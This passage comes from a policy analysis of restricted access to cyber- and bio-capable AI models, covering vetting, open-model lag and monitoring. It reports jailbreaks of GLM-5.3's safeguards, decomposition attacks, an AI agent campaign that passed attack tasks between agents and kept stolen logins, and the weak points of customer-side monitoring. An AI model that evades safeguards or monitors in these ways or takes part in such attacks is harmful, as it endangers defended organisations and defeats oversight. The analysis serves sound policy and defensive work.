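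Outsiders have little independent evidence about either. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues that Anthropic's assessment of that model relied largely on subjective evidence and that the company was less confident in it than before. Anthropic let third parties examine a nearly final version for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The reviewers also wanted Anthropic to give the model more computing power during the tests or justify the amount used, since a model with too little may seem less capable than it is.

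### What a laboratory trial found

Passing a written biology test does not prove that someone can do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models, and the other could use only the internet.

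The AI group did no better overall. About four people in it (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

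So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It is still good evidence against a large benefit, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. This is a serious limit, because Anthropic's findings concern models released about a year later. No similar laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October. On computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI have reportedly done about four times better than novices with only the internet.

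These results are compatible. AI may already be good at supplying knowledge that beginners lack, but unable to give them practical skill. Anthropic's CB-1 judgement goes further. It implies that the knowledge would significantly help someone actually building a weapon, which the only direct trial does not support for earlier models. The restrictions are therefore mostly precautionary. That seems reasonable given the possible damage, but they place a definite burden on scientists, and nobody has reliably measured the danger they are meant to reduce.

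### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who gets past an AI developer's checks must still obtain biological material, and companies that make DNA to order can stop them there. A careful company compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence.

This resembles an AI developer's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but the DNA company has better evidence in one respect, because it sees a precise description of what it is about to make, while an AI developer sees only questions. But the DNA company may know nothing about the customer's wider plan or what they have ordered elsewhere.

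AI can also weaken the screening of DNA orders. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software failed to flag the DNA orders for them. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This helps explain why Anthropic still treats molecular design as dual-use.

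The law on screening is weak. As of early 2026, no American statute required DNA companies to screen their customers. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would require screening. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

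Many large suppliers screen customers voluntarily, but a customer they reject can look for a supplier that doesn't. Anthropic has noted that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised kits and readily available equipment are making the materials easier to get. As access to materials gets easier, preventing misuse depends more on restricting the know-how.

### Why the argument for cyber access does not carry over

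Defenders who use a hacking model to find a software flaw can go straight on to repair it, but discoveries in biology rarely lead so directly to a defence. Learning how to make a virus more dangerous does not produce a vaccine against it, and immunity cannot be distributed to everyone like a software update.

Repair also takes far longer in biology than in software. Covid-19 vaccines are the best case on record, and the first fully tested one took about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. A software maintainer can often fix a known flaw within days if it is urgent enough, although there is a backlog of unpatched open-source flaws.

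Mistakes are also harder to contain in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can disconnect a hacked server and restore its data from a backup, but a contagious disease spreads to people who had nothing to do with the attack, possibly including people on the attacker's own side.

All this favours stricter access in biology, but it does not justify blocking everything. Vaccines take so long to develop that speeding up legitimate research also protects people. Some defences work even before anyone has identified the threat. Good ventilation and masks protect against many airborne diseases, and sewage monitoring can reveal an outbreak early. These measures are biology's closest equivalent to patching software in advance, and developers can support them without teaching anyone how to make a pathogen.

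### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, or to help anyone else make them. A member government therefore cannot lawfully supply an ally with any quantity of biological weapons to deter an attack, though this option remains open for conventional arms and, to some extent, for hacking. Under the sufficiency principle, the maximum offensive biological capability is zero. States can still use deterrence by denial, through vaccines, drugs and early detection.

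The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents according to their purpose. Member states may hold pathogens in types and quantities they can justify for protective or other peaceful uses, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to test a vaccine. The convention has no inspection system to confirm that the laboratory is using the virus for that purpose.

States have exploited that gap. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat had real scientists, real laboratories and an apparently legitimate purpose, so it might well have passed the kind of institutional check that AI developers now use.

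## How the cases compare on who gets access and how widely

In all seven cases, someone withheld a dangerous capability from most people and gave it to a few. The cases differ in who chose the recipients and on what grounds.

| Case | Restricted capability | Who chose the recipients | Main criterion | Form of delivery | The state's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms for Taiwan** | Fighters, missiles and other weapons | The US President and Congress | Taiwan's defensive needs in law; relations with Beijing too in practice | Weapons that the buyer keeps | It is the supplier |
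| **Pegasus** | Spying on phones | NSO and Israel's defence ministry | The country's risk score and type of agency; Israel's foreign relations | Licensed software with built-in limits on targets | Can refuse or restrict any sale |
| **Project Glasswing** | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic | How many people an attack on the organisation could harm | Hosted model; from August 2026 also scan results alone | Opposed one expansion without a formal veto |
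| **June 2026 order** | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US Commerce Department | Nationality, then a list of approved organisations | Hosted models, which Anthropic switched off | Made the decision |
| **OpenAI's Daybreak** | Hacking help that ordinary models refuse | OpenAI | Identity and type of security work | Hosted models with reduced refusals | Tests some models; asked for a limited launch of GPT-5.6 |
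| **Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program** | Hacking help that ordinary safeguards block | Anthropic | Documents that prove security work | Hosted models, with looser safeguards in higher tiers | Reviews applications to the top tier with Anthropic |
| **Biology programs** | Help with dual-use biology | Anthropic and OpenAI | A legitimate research institution | Hosted models, some with adjusted safeguards | Helped develop Anthropic's program |

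Some of the AI programs grant access much more widely than the precedents did. NSO reported having 60 customers in 2021, whereas OpenAI's cyber program had thousands of users within its first year.

The AI developers also choose who gets access on two different grounds. Anthropic chose Glasswing members largely because an attack on them would hurt many people. In the programs that take applications, the two companies look for people who can show competence and care. The first ground can favor a vital but poorly defended water company, and the second an excellent small research team that nobody depends on.

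### The differential access framework

Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) treated these two qualities separately in their differential access framework, published in May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They complained that developers usually based access decisions on how someone might misuse a capability, without systematically asking which defenders could use it safely. The framework offers three approaches, with stricter ones for more capable models.

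Promote Access is for low-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, perhaps by publishing the weights, and may pay important defenders to adopt them. Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer verifies its customers and gives more access to those it trusts more. Deny by Default is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state's hackers. Only a few defenders get these, but the developer is still meant to help others indirectly, for instance with weaker tools derived from the model.

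The framework has six steps. A developer first measures how good its model is at hacking, then sets a goal for the release, which should be specific enough to narrow down the candidates. Next it assesses possible recipients and selects some of them. It chooses one of the three approaches only after selecting recipients. The last two steps are to work out the policies and the technical controls.

The measurement uses a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (an expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). A model is rated by its highest score in any area, so one that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is rated 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level, which fits Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to release one underlying model both as the public Fable 5 and as the restricted Mythos 5.

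The developer judges recipients by maturity (how secure an organisation is and how readily it can adopt AI tools) and criticality (how much other people depend on it). Apple and Microsoft score high on both and are called keystone defenders. Many power and water companies are critical but immature. Both groups get first priority, though the power and water companies need extra help. Independent security researchers come next. Few people depend on them directly, but they can find flaws in widely used software.

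A recipient's role should determine which capability it gets. For example, a model that detects intrusions is more useful to a national emergency response team than to someone working alone to find security flaws.

The paper acknowledges that restricting access has drawbacks. If a hostile state builds or steals a similar model, defenders who never had one will be unprepared, a danger the paper calls an "offensive overhang". Tiered access can also widen the gap between rich and poor organisations.

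### Where the AI programs fall on the scale

Glasswing began somewhere between the two stricter approaches, Manage Access and Deny by Default. Under the 2025 framework, Manage Access includes a scheme in which a developer convenes a small, trusted group of keystone defenders to fix widely used software. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that Glasswing resembles this scheme. Seven of Anthropic's 11 named partners are among the framework's examples of keystone defenders, counting Google Cloud as Google and Linux as the Linux Foundation. But most outsiders had no public way to apply, which is closer to Deny by Default.

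Glasswing fits the framework less well for critical organisations with weak security. The framework groups them with Apple and Microsoft, but Glasswing helps them mainly through their software suppliers. However, Anthropic's decision in August to sell scan results without the model matches the advice to derive weaker tools for wider distribution.

Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program are fairly clear examples of Manage Access. The framework's sample tiers would let vetted researchers write demonstration exploits but not plan an attack on a named target, and the two companies set similar limits. Their top access levels, GPT-6 Cyber approval and Specialized Access, are closer to Deny by Default.

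Both companies are stricter than the framework towards people who work alone. One of the framework's schemes would give many independent researchers monitored access to exploit-writing, but by late 2026 neither OpenAI's Red level nor Anthropic's Red Team tier accepted new applications from individuals. Anthropic's rules also give little weight to criticality, so a certified testing firm can get much more from Claude than a water company can. That may be sensible, since few water companies need to write exploits, but the water company still lacks the extra help the framework recommends. OpenAI's subsidies for local governments and infrastructure operators, which belong under Promote Access, come closest to that help.

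The June order fits the framework worst. The framework lets a developer consider an organisation's ties to adversarial countries, but the Commerce Department's rule treated Canada like China. In practice, the rule also cut off every defender using the two models, against the framework's principle that even the strictest approach should favour defenders. The list of approved organisations that followed on 26 June was Deny by Default, with the state choosing the organisations.

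The scale applies only loosely to biology, because its levels measure hacking skill and most biologists who want access are trying to discover drugs rather than working on defence. Both companies manage access by institution. Only OpenAI's free access for biodefence projects clearly counts as Promote Access.

### The dispute over width

The argument for limiting access to a small group is that finding flaws is faster than repairing them, so this gives the owners of important software a head start on repairs. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that rushing the repairs is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

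The argument that giving fewer people access should also reduce leaks, because fewer people have passwords to lose, is weaker. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that a restricted model becomes a more valuable target, and that its security depends on the developer's contractors as well as on every partner. The people who got into Mythos Preview in April reportedly did so through a contractor, so a shorter list of partners would not have stopped them.

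The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued in June 2026 for open access to the best models. It says that if a bank and an attacker have the same AI system, the bank has the advantage, because it can scan its own source code and fix the flaws it finds, while the attacker has to work from outside. It also argues that when a developer restricts access, smaller defenders are the most likely to go without it, and companies have more reason to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists than on better products.

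The example applies to a bank that writes its own software. But a hospital mostly runs software from other companies, often without the source code, and has to wait for those companies to patch it. Giving the hospital and an attacker the same model could easily leave the hospital worse off.

R Street also doubts that restricting access keeps much capability from attackers. It cites tests by Aisle, a company that sells software repair, in which all eight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. One of the models cost 11 cents per million tokens. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code instead of having them search the whole operating system, and detecting a flaw is easier than exploiting it.

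The Stimson Center article objects to restriction partly because it diverts attention and money from making systems harder to attack. While officials worried about who had Mythos, the Trump administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of CISA, the federal agency that helps protect American networks. The article accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, the first model of its kind, so it disagrees with Anthropic mainly about what should happen next.

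Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped develop differential access, made a similar complaint in June 2026 about how developers have applied it. They wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that most need it. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if somebody uses the time to make and distribute a vaccine. A hospital needs staff who can supervise an AI tool and fit it into systems that have to keep running. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such customers, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for suitable tools, and send engineers to install them. One American programme already spends over $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

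Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that AI developers know too little about the threat. A company lacks the classified intelligence that would show which systems foreign hackers are preparing to attack, and it does not fully know which systems the government's own work depends on. They also object to the price. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which matters to a utility with thousands of machines to protect. Such operators often cannot patch every flaw without interrupting their service, so they need advice on which flaws to fix and what to do about the rest.

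CSIS, another American think tank, reaches much the same conclusion in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*. It wants Congress to pay for work by open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It also warns that AI-based defence has worked best in pilots and controlled settings, so even a well-funded hospital might not immediately get the same benefit.

Some security companies want wider access too. Frank (2026) argues in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense* that advanced models should reach more defenders, provided the developer keeps safeguards and checks authorisation. SpecterOps belongs to OpenAI's partner program and would gain if the program grew. Its position still differs considerably from R Street's, because SpecterOps wants to keep the checks while admitting many more customers.

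Much of the dispute is about what defenders lack. Large software companies have the staff to use a better model almost immediately, so they mainly need access. Hugging Face lacked that access in July 2026, when it could not use the leading closed models to respond to a break-in at the company. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

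Hospitals and volunteer-run software projects seem to lack mainly people. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Giving them a stronger model would mostly have added to their backlog of unpatched flaws, unless it also wrote patches they could trust.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get similar capabilities elsewhere, most likely from an open-weight model. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open models take about eight months to match the best closed ones, and the Stimson Center cited an estimate of six to nine months.

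AISI measured a shorter gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack that AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

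The network result is based on fewer tests, and AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them. AISI also cautioned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump in ability in April.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and by some measures it matched that jump. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of attacking the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, said that models with similar capabilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Using simple techniques,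 they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic sells restricted models, so it has a reason to stress the danger of open ones, but it was also conceding that it had lost most of its lead on this test.

Estimates of the lag still vary with the test.

| Source of the estimate | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| **AISI, separate tasks (July 2026)** | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
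| **AISI, simulated network (July 2026)** | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| **US National Institute of Standards and Technology (September 2026)** | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| **Epoch AI's cyber index (copy of November 2026)** | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The third figure comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and the fourth from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Straits Times also reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks set by Irregular. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. Open models seem closer to the frontier at writing single exploits than at running a long attack.

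The first Glasswing partners had roughly four months from 7 April before an open model, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Organisations that joined on 2 June had two to three months. Customers who could first scan their code with Mythos 5 on 21 August had almost no head start, although Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected competitors to need another 6 to 12 months.

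Four months is long enough for Microsoft or Mozilla to repair much of its own software, but short for everyone who depends on that software, because patches take time to reach them and also give attackers information about the flaws being fixed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked out a flaw from its fix and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page, for about $1,000 in computing. The researchers did this for six recent versions of Firefox. A restricted program that produces thousands of public patches can therefore help attackers too, unless users get the updates quickly.

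The aftermath of GLM-5.3's release gives some evidence of how much the head start mattered. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been an open-weight model from the start, since little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He expected an expensive period of repair more than a collapse.

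This experience is hard to interpret. The damage may have been limited because the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, or because Glasswing's members had already fixed the worst flaws. Disclosures can also rise because defenders are finding more flaws, which would be a good sign.

If open models trail restricted ones by 4 to 7 months, the case for limiting access to a small group of customers is good at release and gets weaker each month. The framework advises developers to reassess their tiers as capabilities change, and suggests Promote Access once open models match a restricted one. By that standard, Anthropic was right to open its program to applications in October, and could reasonably have done so earlier for work that GLM-5.3 already supported.

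The same argument comes up again with each stronger model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168 to take over AISI's harder simulated network, with no human defenders and the model's safeguards switched off. OpenAI began releasing the first Astra model on 3 September, so an open-weight model with similar hacking ability might appear between January and April 2027 if open-weight models continue to lag by the same amount. As of 21 November, most Daybreak Blue customers could still use Astra only with its ordinary safeguards, which leaves them little time to benefit from any head start.

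## What checks on customers can and cannot establish

A head start for defenders is useful only if the supplier can tell defenders from attackers, and the request itself often doesn't show which the customer is. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone trying to make a virus that evades antibodies. The model can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but the user can lie there too, for example by claiming to work in a laboratory. Wybitul therefore wants developers to rely on evidence that is harder to fabricate, such as a verified ID, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

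### Six separate questions

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks try to answer up to six questions, and strong evidence on one of them may be worthless for the others.

| Question | Usual evidence | How it can mislead | What later monitoring adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is the customer?** | Passport, live selfie | Forgeries; a real person applying for someone else | Several accounts that behave as if one person ran them |
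| **Is the organisation real?** | Registration number, address, website | Shell companies, hidden owners | Use that doesn't fit the stated business |
| **Is it competent?** | Certificates, published flaws, past reports | The qualified staff may leave or not do the work | Tests that stray from their target |
| **May it test this target?** | Contract or letter from the owner | Forged, expired or signed by someone without authority | The systems it actually attacks |
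| **Can it keep the access secure?** | Promised controls, audit certificates | Staff may ignore the rules | Signs that someone has stolen a login |
| **What does it intend?** | Statement of purpose, past conduct | Liars can write good statements, and intentions change | Requests that together look like preparation for an attack |

According to Wybitul, an identity check costs under $2 per user and is valuable mainly because it leaves an audit trail and deters some people. Fear of arrest may deter a criminal who has shown a real passport, but it probably won't deter a foreign intelligence officer. Forgery is also getting easier. *Agentic AI Microservice Framework for Deepfake and Document Fraud Detection* (2024) lists replayed videos, face swaps and AI-generated ID cards among the ways to fool an online check.

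Banks must also identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, and turn away anyone on a blacklist, as *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) explains. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes similar checks for companies that export AI chips. The exporter would verify the buyer's ownership, resolve and document any warning signs, and sign a form confirming this. The paper concedes that automated screening depends on the quality of its data, so it may miss a buyer behind several layers of companies. Anthropic asks organisations for their registration details, but its help page includes no request for ownership details. If a hostile buyer took over an approved testing firm, the firm's registration and certificates could stay the same.

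A security testing firm needs permission for each new job, so a single check on the firm cannot establish that it has permission for later ones. For a public website, a supplier could ask for proof that the supplier can check itself, such as a code that only someone in control of the site could publish there. Such proof would be harder to arrange for a factory's internal network.

No document can establish what a customer intends. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for judging when models should refuse biology requests, lists verifying intent among the unsolved problems of giving researchers different levels of access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests asking for a statement of intended use and reviewing it, as many universities review dual-use research. The statement proves little at the time, but the developer can later compare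 it with what the customer does. For example, if a firm that said it would test hospital software starts asking about water pumps, the developer has a reason to contact it.

Some research environments that hold sensitive data use the Five Safes, which cover people, projects, data, settings and outputs. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends such environments for training AI on hazardous biological data. For the check on outputs, someone independent examines the results before they leave the environment. None of the six questions covers this. The check is useful when the answers about a customer are doubtful, because it limits what even a dishonest customer can take away. Anthropic does something similar when it sells scan results without the model.

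### A worked example of screening

In this invented example, 10,000 people apply for access and 1% of them are hostile. A check passes 95% of honest applicants and 5% of hostile ones.

| | Honest | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Apply** | 9,900 | 100 |
| **Get in** | 9,405 | 5 |
| **Fail the check** | 495 | 95 |

Only about one in 1,900 approved users is hostile, but more than four-fifths of the applicants who fail are honest, which is a good reason to let people appeal or try again. Doing so also helps attackers. If all 95 rejected hostile applicants reapplied, and the second check was independent of the first, about five more would get in. Fewer should get in if the reviewer also looks at the first application.

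The example probably overstates how well the check works, because it treats all hostile applicants as alike. Those who pass are likely to be the best prepared, and so perhaps the most dangerous.

Real error rates vary widely, even for the simple question of whether a customer is on a list. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested ways of reviewing sanctions-screening alerts, using public sanctions lists and Turkish spellings of names. A strict rule about dates wrongly cleared 49.1% of the customers it should have passed on for closer review, while a second rule wrongly cleared 1.8%. Both rules also passed on 18% of the innocent customers whose names had set off an alert. One open AI model, gemma-4-31b, wrongly cleared 1.5% of the customers who needed closer review and passed on 0.4% of the innocent ones.

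No AI developer appears to have published comparable rates for its own vetting. It would also be hard to measure how often hostile applicants pass, because those nobody catches look like honest customers.

### User limits and hardware keys

If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, and thefts are independent, an organisation with n users has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of at least one theft that year. The last column shows this chance if hardware keys cut the risk to each account by 90%. Both the 0.1% and the 90% are invented figures.

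| Users | Chance of a theft at 0.1% per account | Chance at 0.01% per account |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| **25** | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| **75** | 7.2% | 0.75% |

Anthropic sets limits of 75 and 25 users for its upper two tiers. Going from 75 users to 25 cuts the risk to about a third, while the keys cut it to about a tenth. On these figures, a firm with 75 users and keys is safer than one with 25 users and no keys, and using both measures is safer still.

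Stolen accounts can also outnumber the hostile applicants who pass vetting. Five hostile applicants passed the check, but thieves would take about nine accounts a year even if each of the 9,405 honest customers had only one, and about 705 if each had 75. Beyond a certain size, a program gains more from more secure logins than from stricter vetting.

If a developer limits the number of users at each customer, a large company may have more testers than accounts. Its staff may then share accounts, which makes it harder to tell who did what. *BioTIER* lists shared credentials among the practical problems with this kind of access.

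The assumption that thefts are independent is also doubtful. An intruder who takes over a company's login system could get every account at once. For the same average number of thefts, losing accounts together makes a theft less likely in any given year but much worse when it happens. Keys may not stop such an intruder, but a limit still restricts how many accounts the intruder gets.

The protection a key gives depends on the process for replacing it, since a thief can claim to have lost one. For individual members of its cyber program, OpenAI switches off passwords, codes sent by email or text, and standard email recovery. A member who loses both the keys and the backup recovery codes may lose the account permanently. Keys also do little against malware on a laptop whose owner has already logged in.

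### Lessons from banking

Banks practise risk-based due diligence, with light checks on ordinary customers and heavier ones on customers who look riskier. AI developers' access tiers follow the same logic. But banks also keep revising their first judgement of a customer. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes risk scores that change with each new transaction, and software that links a customer's scattered accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much more about how to apply for access than about how they review customers later.

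Customers also adapt to the rules. According to the Google DeepMind paper, some people split their transactions across several days or accounts when banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The AI equivalent is a decomposition attack, in which the user breaks a forbidden question into several that look harmless. Wybitul argues that verification makes this harder if the model refuses borderline questions from anyone unverified. He estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The rule would not stop an attacker who had passed verification.

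An AI developer has a harder job than a bank in one respect, because it has to interpret text, while bank transfers come with amounts and recipients. Computing power is easier to measure, so some researchers have proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who rent large amounts of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes legally requiring cloud companies to log each customer's use and cap the amount unverified customers can rent, with regulators inspecting the records. It builds on *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which set out such a scheme, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which argued for extending to American customers the identity checks that the US government was then starting to require for foreign ones.

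These schemes are designed to catch someone training a powerful new model and would miss someone attacking with an existing one, because even a long attack takes little computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated takeovers showed this. Developers of hacking models therefore still have to look at what customers ask for.

### Why verified customers may still be refused

The expected damage from hostile users is h × q × L, where h is the number who get in, q is the chance that each one causes a serious incident, and L is the damage from that incident. Better checks on customers reduce h, but they don't change how much damage one hostile user can do. Monitoring can reduce q, and it can sometimes reduce L by cutting an attack short.

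Suppose that, in the example with five hostile users, q is 1% and honest customers gain $50 million from the release. These figures are also invented.

| Damage from one incident | Expected damage with 5 hostile users | Expected damage if the check lets in a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| **$10 million** | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| **$100 billion** | $5 billion | $500 million |

The first capability is worth releasing with either check, but the second isn't worth releasing with either one. To break even on the second, the developer would need a check 100 times better, and a check that strict would probably turn away many honest customers, which would reduce the benefit of releasing it.

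Wybitul argues that verification need not reduce safety if developers ask for it only where the model would otherwise refuse. Honest users gain because they can prove who they are instead of accepting a refusal. But the claim about safety depends on checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. Deterring that many may be enough for moderately harmful knowledge, but not if one success would be a catastrophe.

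Researchers disagree about where to draw that line. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would let verified virologists use dual-use capabilities and would cut off anyone who tried to get around the safeguards. Cutting people off works well if an attacker needs the model for weeks, but poorly if a single answer is enough. *BioTIER* supports keeping some restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes furthest and sets a boundary above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules. The arithmetic supports withholding such a system from customers, but the case against building it has to rest on other dangers, such as theft of the weights.

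### Monitoring and confidentiality

Much of monitoring's value depends on comparing a customer's prompts over time, which many customers don't want a supplier to do. A system that checks each request and then discards it can miss an attack spread over many sessions. In September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

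Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule to catch such attacks. The rule took effect in June on every platform, even for organisations that had zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Under the older arrangement, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers but normally not the text.

That text can be very sensitive. A security team's prompts may describe unpatched holes in its own network, so a thief could profit from stealing stored prompts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some customers also object because they work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and because they would have to tell all their own customers about each new company that stored data.

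Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic had expected its data retention rule to be unpopular and saw a risk to its business if competitors did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI said it expected to be able to serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Competition therefore discouraged data retention, but both companies responded by redesigning their monitoring instead of abandoning it.

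Anthropic's design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, became available as a public beta in late November. The customer stores 30 days of prompts and responses with its own cloud provider, encrypted with its own keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally runs 15-minute scans for signs of a sophisticated attack or a stolen login. If the software finds any, it alerts the customer, who decides how to respond. It also alerts Anthropic, which cannot read the records behind the alert.

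OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the text can stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's if the customer holds the encryption keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can appeal and may choose to share the text as evidence.

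Both designs suit a bank that wants to know when someone has stolen an employee's account or when an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions. The bank has good reason to investigate and can do so if it has the staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must handle the alerts. The designs are much weaker if the customer itself is hostile, because the alert then goes to the attacker and the developer cannot read the prompts to see what happened. They are more useful for judging whether a customer can keep its access secure than for judging what it intends.

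The developers can still review how some customers use their models. On 2 December Anthropic still required data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, except organisations with an exemption. It also required human review of automated alerts by default. OpenAI's rules of 23 November allow it to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for certain models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read text its classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a hostile customer would know when to stop.

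OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its model processes them. One method is confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read. A related technique, remote attestation, lets the customer verify which program is running there. A developer could put its monitoring software inside the sealed area and prove to customers that nothing else reads their prompts. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Appeals are difficult because the developer cannot tell a false alarm from a real attack unless the customer hands over the prompts, and a hostile customer can refuse or hand over only the harmless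 ones.

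## Whether "enough to deter, not enough to threaten" works for AI

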